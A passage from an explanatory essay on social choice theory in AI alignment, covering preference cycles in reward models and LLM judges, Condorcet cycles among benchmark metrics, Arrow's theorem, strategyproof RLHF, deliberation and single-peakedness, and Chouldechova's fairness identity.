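Some researchers build preference models that allow for cycles and test whether these models predict choices better. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a cyclic component to an ordinary reward. Each response gets the usual score and a set of coordinates. The preference for one response over another depends on the gap between their scores plus a term calculated from their coordinates.

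The simplest version gives each response a score and a position on a circle. It compares two responses by adding the difference in their scores to the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Suppose A, B and C sit at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and have equal scores. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to 70%, so the model predicts that 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. If A's score rises by 1, the model predicts that 87% prefer A to B and 53% prefer A to C, so the cycle disappears. The model can therefore learn a cycle where the data contain one and an ordinary ranking elsewhere.

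Adding this component to a model based on Google's small Gemma-2B-it improved results by 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Huang and colleagues take the model's strong performance on ties as evidence that it handles complex preferences well.

The gain is modest, and it need not come from cycles in human preferences. The new component gives the model more outputs to fit and a mechanism that adjusts their influence for each prompt, and this flexibility could improve predictions even if majority preferences never formed cycles. A tie is also not a cycle, since an ordinary reward model can represent one by giving equal scores. Huang and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data show that the model can learn cycles when they exist, but not that people's preferences contain them. A sharper test would compare this model with an equally flexible one that has no cyclic component,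 using prompts on which the majority preferences of a large panel do cycle.

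## Do AI judges and benchmark metrics meet them?

Developers often use language models as AI judges to compare responses in place of annotators. They also rank whole models by benchmark metrics such as accuracy and speed. Cycles can arise in two ways. A single judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so it lacks the consistent ranking that voting theory assumes each voter has. Or several metrics may each rank the models consistently but produce a cycle when combined by majority vote. Single-peakedness and similar restrictions can prevent only the second kind, because they are conditions on how voters' rankings relate to one another.

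### Judges without a consistent ranking

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, two judges that are now several generations old. They used the AlpacaEval benchmark, on which an AI judge normally compares each model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. They changed this procedure by taking three models at a time and having the judge compare their responses to each instruction in pairs. Judges tend to favour a response because of its place in the prompt, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

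GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in ability, and on 8.5% when they were closely matched. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the figure was 21–23% whichever models it compared, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. Presentation order explains much of this inconsistency, and affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were also inconsistent on some instructions where the order made no difference.

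When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models. A few contradictory verdicts rarely reverse the result when one model wins on most instructions. The averages still did not fit a single scale exactly. As a contestant, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula therefore predicts the same 68% win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rate was 72%. Such gaps matter for leaderboards that compare every model with one baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank no matter which of the 20 was the baseline.

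### Are stronger judges more consistent?

Newer judges are not always more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* found cycles in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, but in 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5, both newer models.

Larger judges are usually more consistent. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of five-response sets that contained at least one inconsistency. The share fell from 55% for a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters to 37% for one with 8 billion and 15% for one with 70 billion. These rates look high next to those of Xu and colleagues partly because five responses contain ten sets of three, and one inconsistency is enough to count. However, a Gemma judge with 9 billion parameters was more consistent than the 27-billion-parameter version. A reasoning model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama was also inconsistent on 45% of sets of four, compared with 20%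 for the ordinary version.

Even strong judges struggle to compare closely matched answers. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions. Inconsistency was about three times as high when one model wrote all six answers as when six models of varying ability did. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, and human judges were also often inconsistent. Feng and colleagues also count a verdict as unstable if it changes when two answers swap places, so this figure is not a rate of cycles.

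The best judges may be starting to break this pattern. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how often 16 judges changed their verdict when the answers swapped places. The median rate rose from 9% on a standard benchmark to 17% on a harder one, but the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about 40% on the harder benchmark.

### Most inconsistencies involve ties

Many evaluations compare each pair of responses in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. These ties can make a judge look inconsistent even when its preferences contain no cycle. Suppose three responses have qualities of 1, 2 and 3, and a judge cannot detect a difference smaller than 1.5. The judge ties the first with the second and the second with the third, but prefers the third to the first. This violates the rule that ties should be transitive, although one score per response and the 1.5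 threshold explain every verdict.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six fairly small judges, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, on 200 school texts and 200 student essays. They report strict cycles in 0.0% of sets of three for every judge. Between 4% and 29% of the sets were inconsistent in other ways, mostly through two ties and a win, as in the example above. The larger judge in each family had fewer inconsistencies on both the school texts and the essays. They also report that ties account for 85–90% of the violations that Wang and colleagues found.

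Breaking the ties removes most of those violations. Wang and colleagues added the probabilities a judge gave to each verdict in the two orders, then took the most likely verdict. The share of inconsistent sets of five fell from 15% to 4% for the largest Llama judge and from 24% to 6% for GPT-4o.

A judge that often ties can still produce a useful ranking. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano, but its overall ranking matched the teachers' about as well as GPT-5.4 nano's did. Most of Gemma's changed verdicts were on texts of similar quality, where a mistake does little harm to the overall ranking.

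If close pairs cause most cycles, the share of three-item sets that form cycles should fall when a list covers a wider range of quality. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share stayed roughly constant when small open models ranked longer lists of emergency patients or homeless households. This doesn't test the prediction, because the shorter lists were random samples of the longer ones. Every set of three was equally likely to be drawn, so the average share would stay constant whatever caused the cycles. The paper's comparison of models is more informative. A Llama judge had the fewest cycles on all four data sets, but a Qwen judge's final rankings changed least from one run to the next. A judge can therefore rank consistently within each run and still change its ranking between runs.

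Developers can avoid cycles by having the judge score each response separately, as a reward model does, but this produces more ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), separate scores tied on 60% of 7,000 pairs, while direct comparison tied on 4%. Many of the tied responses differed in quality. When the scores tied but the reference standard favoured one response, direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time.

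### Averages can hide a judge's inconsistency

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and avoiding physical harm. They gave each model 12 sets of comparisons, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders.

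In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking of the seven principles fitted all of a model's majority choices. Random choices would fit a ranking in only about one set in 400, so the models' choices were far from random. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of 12 sets. But in 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the pattern of violations. The models answered without reasoning first, which may have made their choices less stable.

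When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over its 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, but the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found no cycles between whole models, but that is weak evidence that the judge was consistent on each instruction.

### A cycle among three metrics

Gordienko and colleagues treat metrics as voters and models as alternatives. Most of their data come from HELM, an evaluation suite that records several metrics for each model, and its results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. On formal logic, three metrics rank three models as follows:

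| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen 1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen 1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen 1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen on accuracy and length, Qwen beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. If each metric is treated as a voter, these results form a Condorcet cycle.

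The cycle depends on the length metric, which is of doubtful value. The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter, so lengths of one to two bytes probably show only whether a model adds an extra character. Without the length metric, only two voters remain, so there is no cycle.

Leaderboards often avoid cycles by averaging each model's ranks, but this amounts to Borda scoring, which violates independence. Gordienko and colleagues started with the 15 most accurate models in each of 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding one more model could reverse the order of two already on the list. In world history, for example, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it.

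### How often the conditions hold

For their main test, Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of three to nine models with 42 sets of three to six metrics, which gave 3,486 configurations. Four of the six available metrics measure accuracy, and the other two, time and length, measure efficiency. Each configuration has one profile for each of the 57 subjects. The table shows how many configurations met each condition on every subject. Near-consensus here means that any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

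| Condition | All 3,486 configurations | 415 with accuracy metrics only | 3,071 with an efficiency metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 40.9% | 99.0% | 33.1% |
| Group-separable | 34.7% | 88.0% | 27.5% |
| Near-consensus | 13.2% | 79.3% | 4.3% |

The majority ranking was consistent in 93.65% of the 198,702 individual profiles, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

The 40.9% figure depends partly on how the researchers broke ties between models. They used alphabetical order for every metric, which makes the rankings more alike. With random tie-breaking, the share of configurations that were single-peaked on all subjects fell to 30.3%, although the share of individual profiles that were single-peaked hardly changed.

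### Why a cycle still turns up in 51 of 57 subjects

Gordienko and colleagues also report finding a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is compatible with consistent majorities in 93.65% of profiles, because they counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle under any three metrics. With 22 models and six metrics, there are up to 1,540 sets of three models and 20 sets of three metrics, or 30,800 combinations per subject. If only one combination in a thousand had a cycle, a subject would still contain about 30 cycles.

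The search also used different metrics. It included only one of the main test's four accuracy measures, alongside time, length and three others, so near-identical metrics were less likely to form a majority.

The same arithmetic applies to AI judges. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When a Llama judge assessed coherence, only 0.8% of the sets of three summaries formed a cycle, but a third of the documents had at least one. Eight summaries form 56 sets of three, so independent cycles at that rate would affect 36% of documents. With a Mistral judge, 4.1% of the sets formed a cycle. Independent cycles at that rate would affect about 90% of documents, but only half had one. The Mistral judge's cycles were more concentrated, with 17 in one document.

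For a leaderboard, the relevant rate is the one for the models and metrics it uses, because a cycle among three weak models under metrics nobody reports does no harm.

### Several criteria, or one measured several times?

The four accuracy metrics differ only in how they treat extra text and small formatting differences. Their agreement therefore shows that similar ways of measuring one criterion give similar results, not that different criteria agree.

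These near-copies also affect the mixed sets. If two of three metrics give the same ranking, they win every contest and the third has no influence. Majorities are then consistent for the same reason that Zelig, the conformist committee member in the earlier example, always got his way. Accuracy metrics form a majority in 32 of the 42 metric sets. Gordienko and colleagues' results for sets of three metrics show the effect:

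| Metrics | Single-peaked profiles | Profiles with consistent majorities |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.8% | 80.8% |
| Random rankings | 46.1% | 80–83% |

When accuracy, time and length each count as one vote, the profiles are single-peaked less often than random rankings would be, and majorities are consistent about as often as they would be by chance. The high overall rate of consistency therefore comes mostly from counting accuracy more than once.

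Gordienko and colleagues also tested two collections of results for ordinary classification algorithms, PMLB and OpenML. In the table, a consistent ranking means that the majority contests rank all the models without a cycle, and a winner is a model that beats every other one:

| Collection and metrics | Meets a sufficient condition | Consistent ranking | Has a winner | Winner expected by chance |
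|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU: accuracy, time, length | 65% | 81% | 84% | 89% |
| PMLB: accuracy, two kinds of robustness | 27% | 81% | 95% | 80% |
| OpenML: accuracy, training time, test time | 5% | 50% | 76% | 76% |

On OpenML, only 4 of the 80 data sets met a sufficient condition for a consistent ranking, but 40 had one. Those 40 are weak evidence of hidden structure, because OpenML has a winner exactly as often as random rankings of seven algorithms would produce one. PMLB's results are well above chance. Its three metrics are closely related, since they all concern how accurate a classifier is and how well it copes with altered data.

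Rankings by different metrics can be single-peaked even when each metric puts a different model first. On questions about human ageing, the accuracy ranking puts a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo first, then GPT-4, then GPT-3.5. The time ranking is the exact reverse, and the length ranking puts GPT-4 first. The three rankings are single-peaked on an axis from the most accurate model to the fastest, and GPT-4, in the middle, is the Condorcet winner. In 760 of HELM's 4,731 profiles for accuracy, time and length, each metric ranked a different model first, and about a third of those 760 met one of the conditions.

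Even a consistent ranking may depend on small differences. Gordienko and colleagues found that changing running times by up to 5% could alter the majority ranking in 19% of the profiles where it was consistent, and could change the winner in 8%.

Removing uninformative metrics can also settle a ranking. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) scored four models on 253 answers from Japanese companies to investors' questions, using five metrics based on the same labels. Three ways of combining the metrics did not all rank the two closest models in the same order. One metric gave so much credit for near misses that always guessing the most common label scored 91%, and another depended on a category with only two examples. After Chang and colleagues dropped both metrics, all three methods gave the same ranking.

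A panel of AI judges raises the same problem as a set of similar metrics. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that six leading judges made such similar errors on RewardBench, a test for reward models, that they were worth only about 1.9 independent judges. Adding five open-weight judges raised this to 3.8. If the judges on a panel rarely form a majority cycle, it may be because they make the same mistakes.

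### Do criteria with fixed rankings face Arrow's theorem?

Philosophers of science have debated whether Arrow's theorem applies to criteria. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1977 that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and that no method of combining these is uniquely correct. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011), Samir Okasha treated the criteria as voters and the theories as alternatives. He argued that if Arrow's conditions are reasonable for theory choice, the problem is worse than Kuhn thought, because no acceptable method exists.

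Michael Morreau replied that this argument needs universal domain, which is hard to justify for criteria. A voter could have preferred a different candidate, but a theory could not have been simpler than it is. If the simplicity ranking of a given set of theories is fixed, a method for choosing among them need not cover profiles that rank their simplicity differently. Without those profiles, Arrow's proof may fail, and there may be many acceptable methods, as Kuhn believed.

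In the extreme case where a rule only ever faces the one profile in the formal logic example, ranking the models in the order GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Qwen meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Weak Pareto requires nothing, because the three metrics never all agree on how to rank a pair. Independence requires nothing either, because there is only one profile. No metric is a dictator, because none of them gives that ranking. But the rankings GPT-3.5, Qwen, GPT-4 and Qwen, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 also pass, so the conditions don't settle which model is best.

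They even exclude some sensible answers. Each of those three rankings contradicts two of the three majority results. The accuracy ranking contradicts only one, but adopting it would make accuracy a dictator by Arrow's definition. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply in this case, by Morreau's argument, but the majority cycle remains.

Benchmarks fall between this extreme and universal domain. Gordienko and colleagues note that benchmark data do not produce every possible profile. But the same metrics can rank the same models differently in each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and new models arrive constantly, so a leaderboard's rule has to cover many profiles. Morreau acknowledged that some versions of Arrow's theorem need only a sufficiently varied domain. According to *Metritocracy* (2025), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt proved an Arrow-style impossibility result for benchmarks in 2024.

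Okasha's own proposal for escaping the impossibility was to use more information than rankings contain, an idea that goes back to Sen. This is easier with metrics than with votes because metrics are already numbers. On formal logic, GPT-4 is 16 percentage points more accurate than Qwen but takes 0.17 seconds longer. If length does not matter, GPT-4 is better than Qwen unless saving a second is worth more than about 94 points of accuracy. Qwen beats GPT-3.5 on both measures, so no exchange rate between accuracy and time produces a cycle. Somebody still has to choose the rate, because the metrics don't determine it.

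## Can feedback be collected so that the conditions hold?

Developers decide what to ask annotators, whether the annotators talk to one another first, what kind of reward model to fit and which responses to compare. Any of these decisions can add structure that people's original preferences lack, but each also hides some of the disagreement.

### One scale at a time

Suppose a developer asks five annotators how long, how cautious and how direct an assistant's answers should be, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Single-peaked preferences are plausible on any one of these scales. If they hold, the median beats every other point on that scale, and nobody gains by exaggerating. The annotators give these ideals:

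| Annotator | Length | Caution | Directness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose each annotator judges a complete answer by adding up its gaps from their ideal on the three scales. For annotator 1, the median package (2, 2, 2) has a total gap of 4, while (4, 4, 4) has a gap of only 2. Annotators 2 and 3 have the same totals, so (4, 4, 4) beats the median package by three votes to two, even though each of these three annotators is in the minority on two of the scales.

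The package (4, 4, 4) loses to (4, 4, 2) by three votes to two, and (4, 4, 2) loses to the median package by two votes to one, with two annotators indifferent. Majority preferences over packages therefore form a cycle, although each scale has a clear winner.

There is still a case for the median package. Its gaps add up to 12 across the five annotators, compared with 18 for (4, 4, 4), which annotators 4 and 5 strongly dislike. When people judge packages by adding up gaps, no package has a lower total than the median one.

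That defence fails if people mind one large gap more than several small ones. Suppose three annotators have the ideals (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 4), and judge packages by straight-line distance. The median package, (1, 1, 1), is at a squared distance of 9 from each ideal. But (2, 2, 2) is at a squared distance of 6 from each, so all three annotators prefer it, and the median violates weak Pareto. The developer could not discover this from the annotators' separate answers, which don't show how people trade one scale off against another, or whether they prefer long responses only when the responses are also cautious.

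### Taking the median of reward weights

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the median to RLHF. The method uses each annotator's comparisons to estimate how much weight they give to each feature on a known list, then takes the median weight for each feature. It trains the model to score well by those medians, allowing for errors in the estimates.

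The aim is to stop people from gaining by misreporting, as they can when a developer adds up everyone's rewards. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, response A scores 0.5 on each of two features, and response B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. One annotator cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. If both are honest, A wins with a total reward of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature, A's total falls to 0.5 and that annotator's preferred response, B, wins.

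Preventing such manipulation in every possible case is costly. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k annotators, any method that leaves nobody a reason to lie achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. Their own method avoids this limit by assuming a narrower domain:

- Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features.
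- The model can produce every combination of average feature levels within a box, so that raising one feature never limits another.
- Each annotator's comparisons are informative about all the ways the model might end up behaving.

Under these assumptions the method is approximately strategyproof. The most anyone can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator, so collecting four times as many comparisons from each annotator halves the maximum gain.

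The result depends largely on the box assumption, which is that features don't constrain one another. Under this assumption, the best policy pushes each feature to whichever end of its range the median weight favours. With accurate estimates, that amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature, so the package problem returns. The assumption is also strong for text, since an answer cannot be very short and also contain every relevant warning.

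Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that the result approaches the best average reward as annotators and comparisons increase. The proof relies on the median weight approaching the average weight, which may not happen when opinions are skewed. If three people in five give a feature a weight of 1 and the other two give it −4, the median is 1 but the average is −1.

### Letting people deliberate first

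Discussion might bring people's preferences closer to single-peaked before they vote. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested this with nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, then bring participants together for a weekend to discuss an issue in small groups and question experts. Participants then answer the original questions again.

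List and colleagues measure closeness to single-peakedness as the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit one axis. With strict rankings this share is at least 67% for three options, 33% for four and 13% for five. The polls covered 13 issues:

| Issue | Options | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing tax revenue between towns, New Haven | 4 | 52% | 80% |
| Electricity policies, Texas (average of six polls) | 4 | 48% | 60% |
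| Goals for electricity supply, Texas (average of three polls) | 4 or 5 | 31% | 42% |
| Airport expansion, New Haven | 3 | 77% | 81% |
| Australian head of state | 3 | 83% | 78% |
| British monarchy | 3 | 65% | 65% |

The average rise was 10 percentage points. It came entirely from the ten less familiar issues. The average for the last three, which had already received wide public attention, barely changed. The largest rise was on revenue sharing, whose options run in an obvious order from full local control to compulsory sharing. The British rankings show little sign of a common axis even after deliberation. Their figure is slightly below the 67% minimum because some participants ranked options as tied.

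Agreement on a favourite rose on only four of the 13 issues. In one Texas poll, the chance that two randomly chosen participants had the same favourite policy fell from 54% to 28%, even as the share who fitted the best axis rose from 37% to 50%.

An experiment in New Haven supports the view that discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first. In each half, most or all of the rise in closeness on revenue sharing came in the period when that half discussed it.

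However, the polls can't show that deliberation removes cycles at the top of a majority ranking, because every issue had a Condorcet winner before and after deliberation. The winner changed on eight of the 13 issues, so a developer who trained a model on rankings collected after deliberation would often be following views that people reached after a weekend of study, which most users will not have done. Deliberation also works better for a few general policies than for thousands of individual responses.

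### Do people agree on what the question is about?

List and colleagues explain the rise by meta-agreement, agreement on what is at stake without agreement on what to do. People first settle on a common dimension, such as the trade-off between cost and clean energy. They then agree where the options lie on it, with coal cheap and dirty, gas in between, and wind clean and expensive. Finally, each person picks a favourite point and ranks the options by their distance from it.

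Another explanation is that participants copied rankings from politicians they trust. To test this, List and colleagues divided participants by how well they answered factual questions at the end. Closeness rose by 15 points among the better informed and by 5 among the rest, which suggests learning played a part. But nobody was assigned to learn more, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

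*On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012) argues that meta-agreement is much more demanding than it sounds. Suppose people are debating options in terms of productivity and fairness. To reach meta-agreement, they must mean the same thing by each word, agree on the facts about every option, and treat the two values as opposites, so that one option is more productive than another exactly when it is less fair. Political disputes are often about these same matters. For example, people who all support gender equality may disagree about whether different retirement ages for men and women promote it.

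Ottonelli and Porello also discuss two objections by Jonathan Aldred. The first is that some dimensions, such as hair colour, have no natural order. The second is that even when a dimension has a natural order, as hair length does, someone may like both extremes better than the middle. Defenders of meta-agreement can reply that this person is judging by something else, such as how fashionable the hair looks. But Ottonelli and Porello warn that the theory then makes anyone with an unusual way of seeing the question look irrational.

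These criticisms concern the explanation more than the measurements. Rankings can become closer to single-peaked even if people have different reasons for them, and Black's theorem does not depend on the reasons. The criticisms matter more if a developer tries to produce agreement quickly by telling annotators in a written guideline which dimension to use. The annotators' rankings may then fit an axis because the developer chose it.

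### Restricting the reward model

Developers can also limit the reward model to a simple form, such as a weighted sum of a response's features. This restricts the rankings that aggregation can produce but doesn't restrict the rankings that people hold. If majorities of annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, they still do after the developer fits the model.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) call this setting linear social choice in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. They assume that every annotator's own ranking also comes from a weighted sum of features. This restricts the domain only weakly, because weighted sums of just two features can produce all six rankings of three responses. They note that a consistent majority ranking may therefore not exist. Even when one does, there may be no weighted sum that reproduces it.

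As noted earlier, a reward model limited in this way can violate weak Pareto. The following example shows how. It uses an idea from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, which treats written principles as the voters. Helpfulness has two votes and harmlessness has one. They score four responses out of 100:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reward relative to C |
|---|---|---|---|
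| A | 50 | 10 | 0.86 |
| B | 15 | 60 | 0.41 |
| C | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| D | 11 | 91 | −0.02 |

D is both more helpful and more harmless than C, but Bradley-Terry training on all six pairs gives D the lower reward. The learned weights are about −0.008 for helpfulness and −0.015 for harmlessness, so the reward model penalises both qualities that the principles are meant to promote.

The two votes for helpfulness favour A over B and B over C. The votes split two to one on both pairs, so the training penalty is lowest when the reward rises by about the same amount from C to B as from B to A. Helpfulness rises by 5 points and then 35 over those steps, while harmlessness falls by 30 and then 50. The falls are closer to equal, so the model learns to reward a lack of harmlessness. The unanimous verdict on C and D has little influence because their scores are so close.

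Ge and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. When the reward is a weighted sum, Bradley-Terry training and a broad family of similar methods can violate weak Pareto, and they can miss a consistent majority ranking that some weighted sum would have reproduced. Training on majority-vote labels fixes the second failure but not the first, because any linear rule that uses only the majority's preferences must sometimes violate weak Pareto. Ge and colleagues design a rule that avoids both failures, but it compares majorities directly instead of minimising a training loss.

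*Enforcing Axioms* examines whether developers can keep ordinary training and fix the problem another way. A more flexible reward model is not enough, because violations remain possible with polynomials of any fixed degree and, if the parameters are suitably limited, with simple neural networks of any fixed width of two or more.

Changing the comparisons is more promising. The paper represents each comparison as an arrow from one response to the other in feature space. If the arrows have the same length and point evenly in all directions, training a weighted sum always respects weak Pareto, provided that at least two voters differ. In the example above, scaling all the arrows to the same length is enough to make both weights positive and put D above C. But equal lengths alone don't guarantee weak Pareto, and real data will rarely cover all directions evenly.

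Even this ideal data does not guarantee that the reward model follows a consistent majority ranking, and the paper questions whether it should. If 51% of voters want one direction and 49% another, following the majority ignores the 49% completely, and a two-point shift in opinion would reverse the outcome, so a developer might prefer a compromise.

### Who chooses the menu?

A majority cycle needs at least three options, so a developer can avoid one by offering only two responses to each prompt. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that voting separately on each pair also gives nobody a reason to lie. They assume that each person's benefit from the model is the sum of the benefits from its separate choices.

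Under that assumption, the package problem can occur across prompts as it did across scales. Suppose five annotators vote on three prompts, each with two possible responses, and split as they did over length, caution and directness. If they care equally about every prompt, three of the five would prefer a model that gave the losing response to every prompt over one that gave the winning response to every prompt.

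When voters compare only two of the available responses, the choice of pair may determine the winner. With Condorcet's three voters, a developer can make any of the three responses win by choosing which pair to offer, and the votes on that pair don't show that the third response would have beaten the winner.

The menu often comes from sampling a language model, which can exclude a lot without anyone intending it. As noted earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that most ordinary samples left out at least one set of values. A developer could instead ask people with different views to propose responses, which would make the menu fairer but would also make cycles possible again.

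### Dividing people into groups

The remaining option is to sort people into like-minded groups and train a separate model for each. If everyone in a group has nearly the same ranking, votes within that group won't form a cycle. This fails when one default must serve everyone, as with a rule for allocating donated kidneys. If Condorcet's three voters stand for three equally large groups, each group is unanimous, but a vote across all three groups on the default still forms a cycle.

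The developer can also affect the result by choosing how to group people. Suppose that five people want cautious answers and four want direct ones. If the developer puts the five in one group, splits the four into two pairs and gives each group one vote, direct answers win by two votes to one. Every group is unanimous, so checking for agreement within groups would not reveal the problem. Weighting groups by size would fix this, but it would not remove Condorcet's cycle.

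It is also hard to tell who is like-minded when each person has seen only a few responses. *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (Sargsyan, 2026) studies how to merge partial rankings from different sources. Suppose one annotator has compared only A and B and prefers A, another only B and C and prefers B, and a third only C and A and prefers C. No two have judged the same pair, so none contradicts another. But if a developer merges them into one group, no single ranking fits all three.

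Sargsyan shows that merging can move a conflict inside a group in this way, so that counting disagreements between groups no longer detects it. The method requires everyone in a group to agree on the items they share, which is stricter than majority rule. If each of the three annotators judged every pair, two could outvote the third, but their present answers don't show how they would vote.

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how a single model affects people who disagree. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators from Meta's Community Alignment data and compared several ways of combining them. Ordinary RLHF left some people worse off than choosing between the two responses at random would have. So did a model that maximised average benefit and one that gave nobody a reason to lie about their preferences.

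A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum benefit for every person and maximising the average benefit subject to that minimum. In the Community Alignment data, the average fell as the minimum rose, mostly because of a small number of people whose preferences were hard to accommodate. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this gives power to whoever sets the minimum and decides how much each person counts. They add that developers using ordinary RLHF already make the second decision implicitly when they choose annotators.

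## When do equal base rates reconcile fairness criteria, and do AI deployments have them?

Single-peakedness and similar conditions restrict how people may rank options. The corresponding condition in algorithmic fairness, equal base rates, restricts the facts about the people a system judges. The same share of each group must have the outcome that the system is built to predict.

### Three rates from one table

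Suppose a lender's model flags applicants whom it expects to default. To test the model, the lender makes every loan anyway and waits to see who repays. There are 1,000 applicants in each of two groups:

| | Group 1, flagged | Group 1, not flagged | Group 2, flagged | Group 2, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 400 | 100 | 160 | 40 |
| Repaid | 100 | 400 | 40 | 760 |

Half of group 1 and a fifth of group 2 defaulted, so the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. Three more rates describe how well the model did:

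- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do default. It is 400 out of 500 in group 1 and 160 out of 200 in group 2, which is 0.8 in both.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of defaulters whom the model misses. It is 100 out of 500 and 40 out of 200, which is 0.2 in both.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of repayers whom the model wrongly flags. It is 100 out of 500 in group 1, or 0.20, but only 40 out of 800 in group 2, or 0.05.

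Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values (PPVs) across groups, so that a flag is equally reliable whichever group a person belongs to. Error rate balance, also called equalised odds, requires equal false positive and false negative rates, so that people with the same actual outcome run the same risk of a mistake in every group.

Many models give a probability instead of a flag. Such a score is calibrated if it matches the share of people in each group who have the outcome, so that 30% of those who score 0.3 have it. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If the lender flags everyone who scores above 0.5, and most flagged people score 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in the other, flags will be correct more often in the second group.

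### Chouldechova's identity

The unequal false positive rates in the table follow from the other numbers. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN defaulters, and the model catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who repaid gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

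With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8, and their product is 0.2. The first factor is 1 when the base rate is 0.5 and 0.25 when it is 0.2. The false positive rates must therefore be 0.20 and 0.05 for any model that gives both groups this PPV and FNR.

The lender could equalise the error rates instead. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of group 2's repayers, it would flag 160 of them alongside the 160 defaulters. Its PPV for group 2 would fall to 0.5, meaning half the people flagged in that group would have repaid. Under the first policy, repayers in group 1 are four times as likely as those in group 2 to be wrongly flagged. The lender can therefore choose which group the base rate gap disadvantages.

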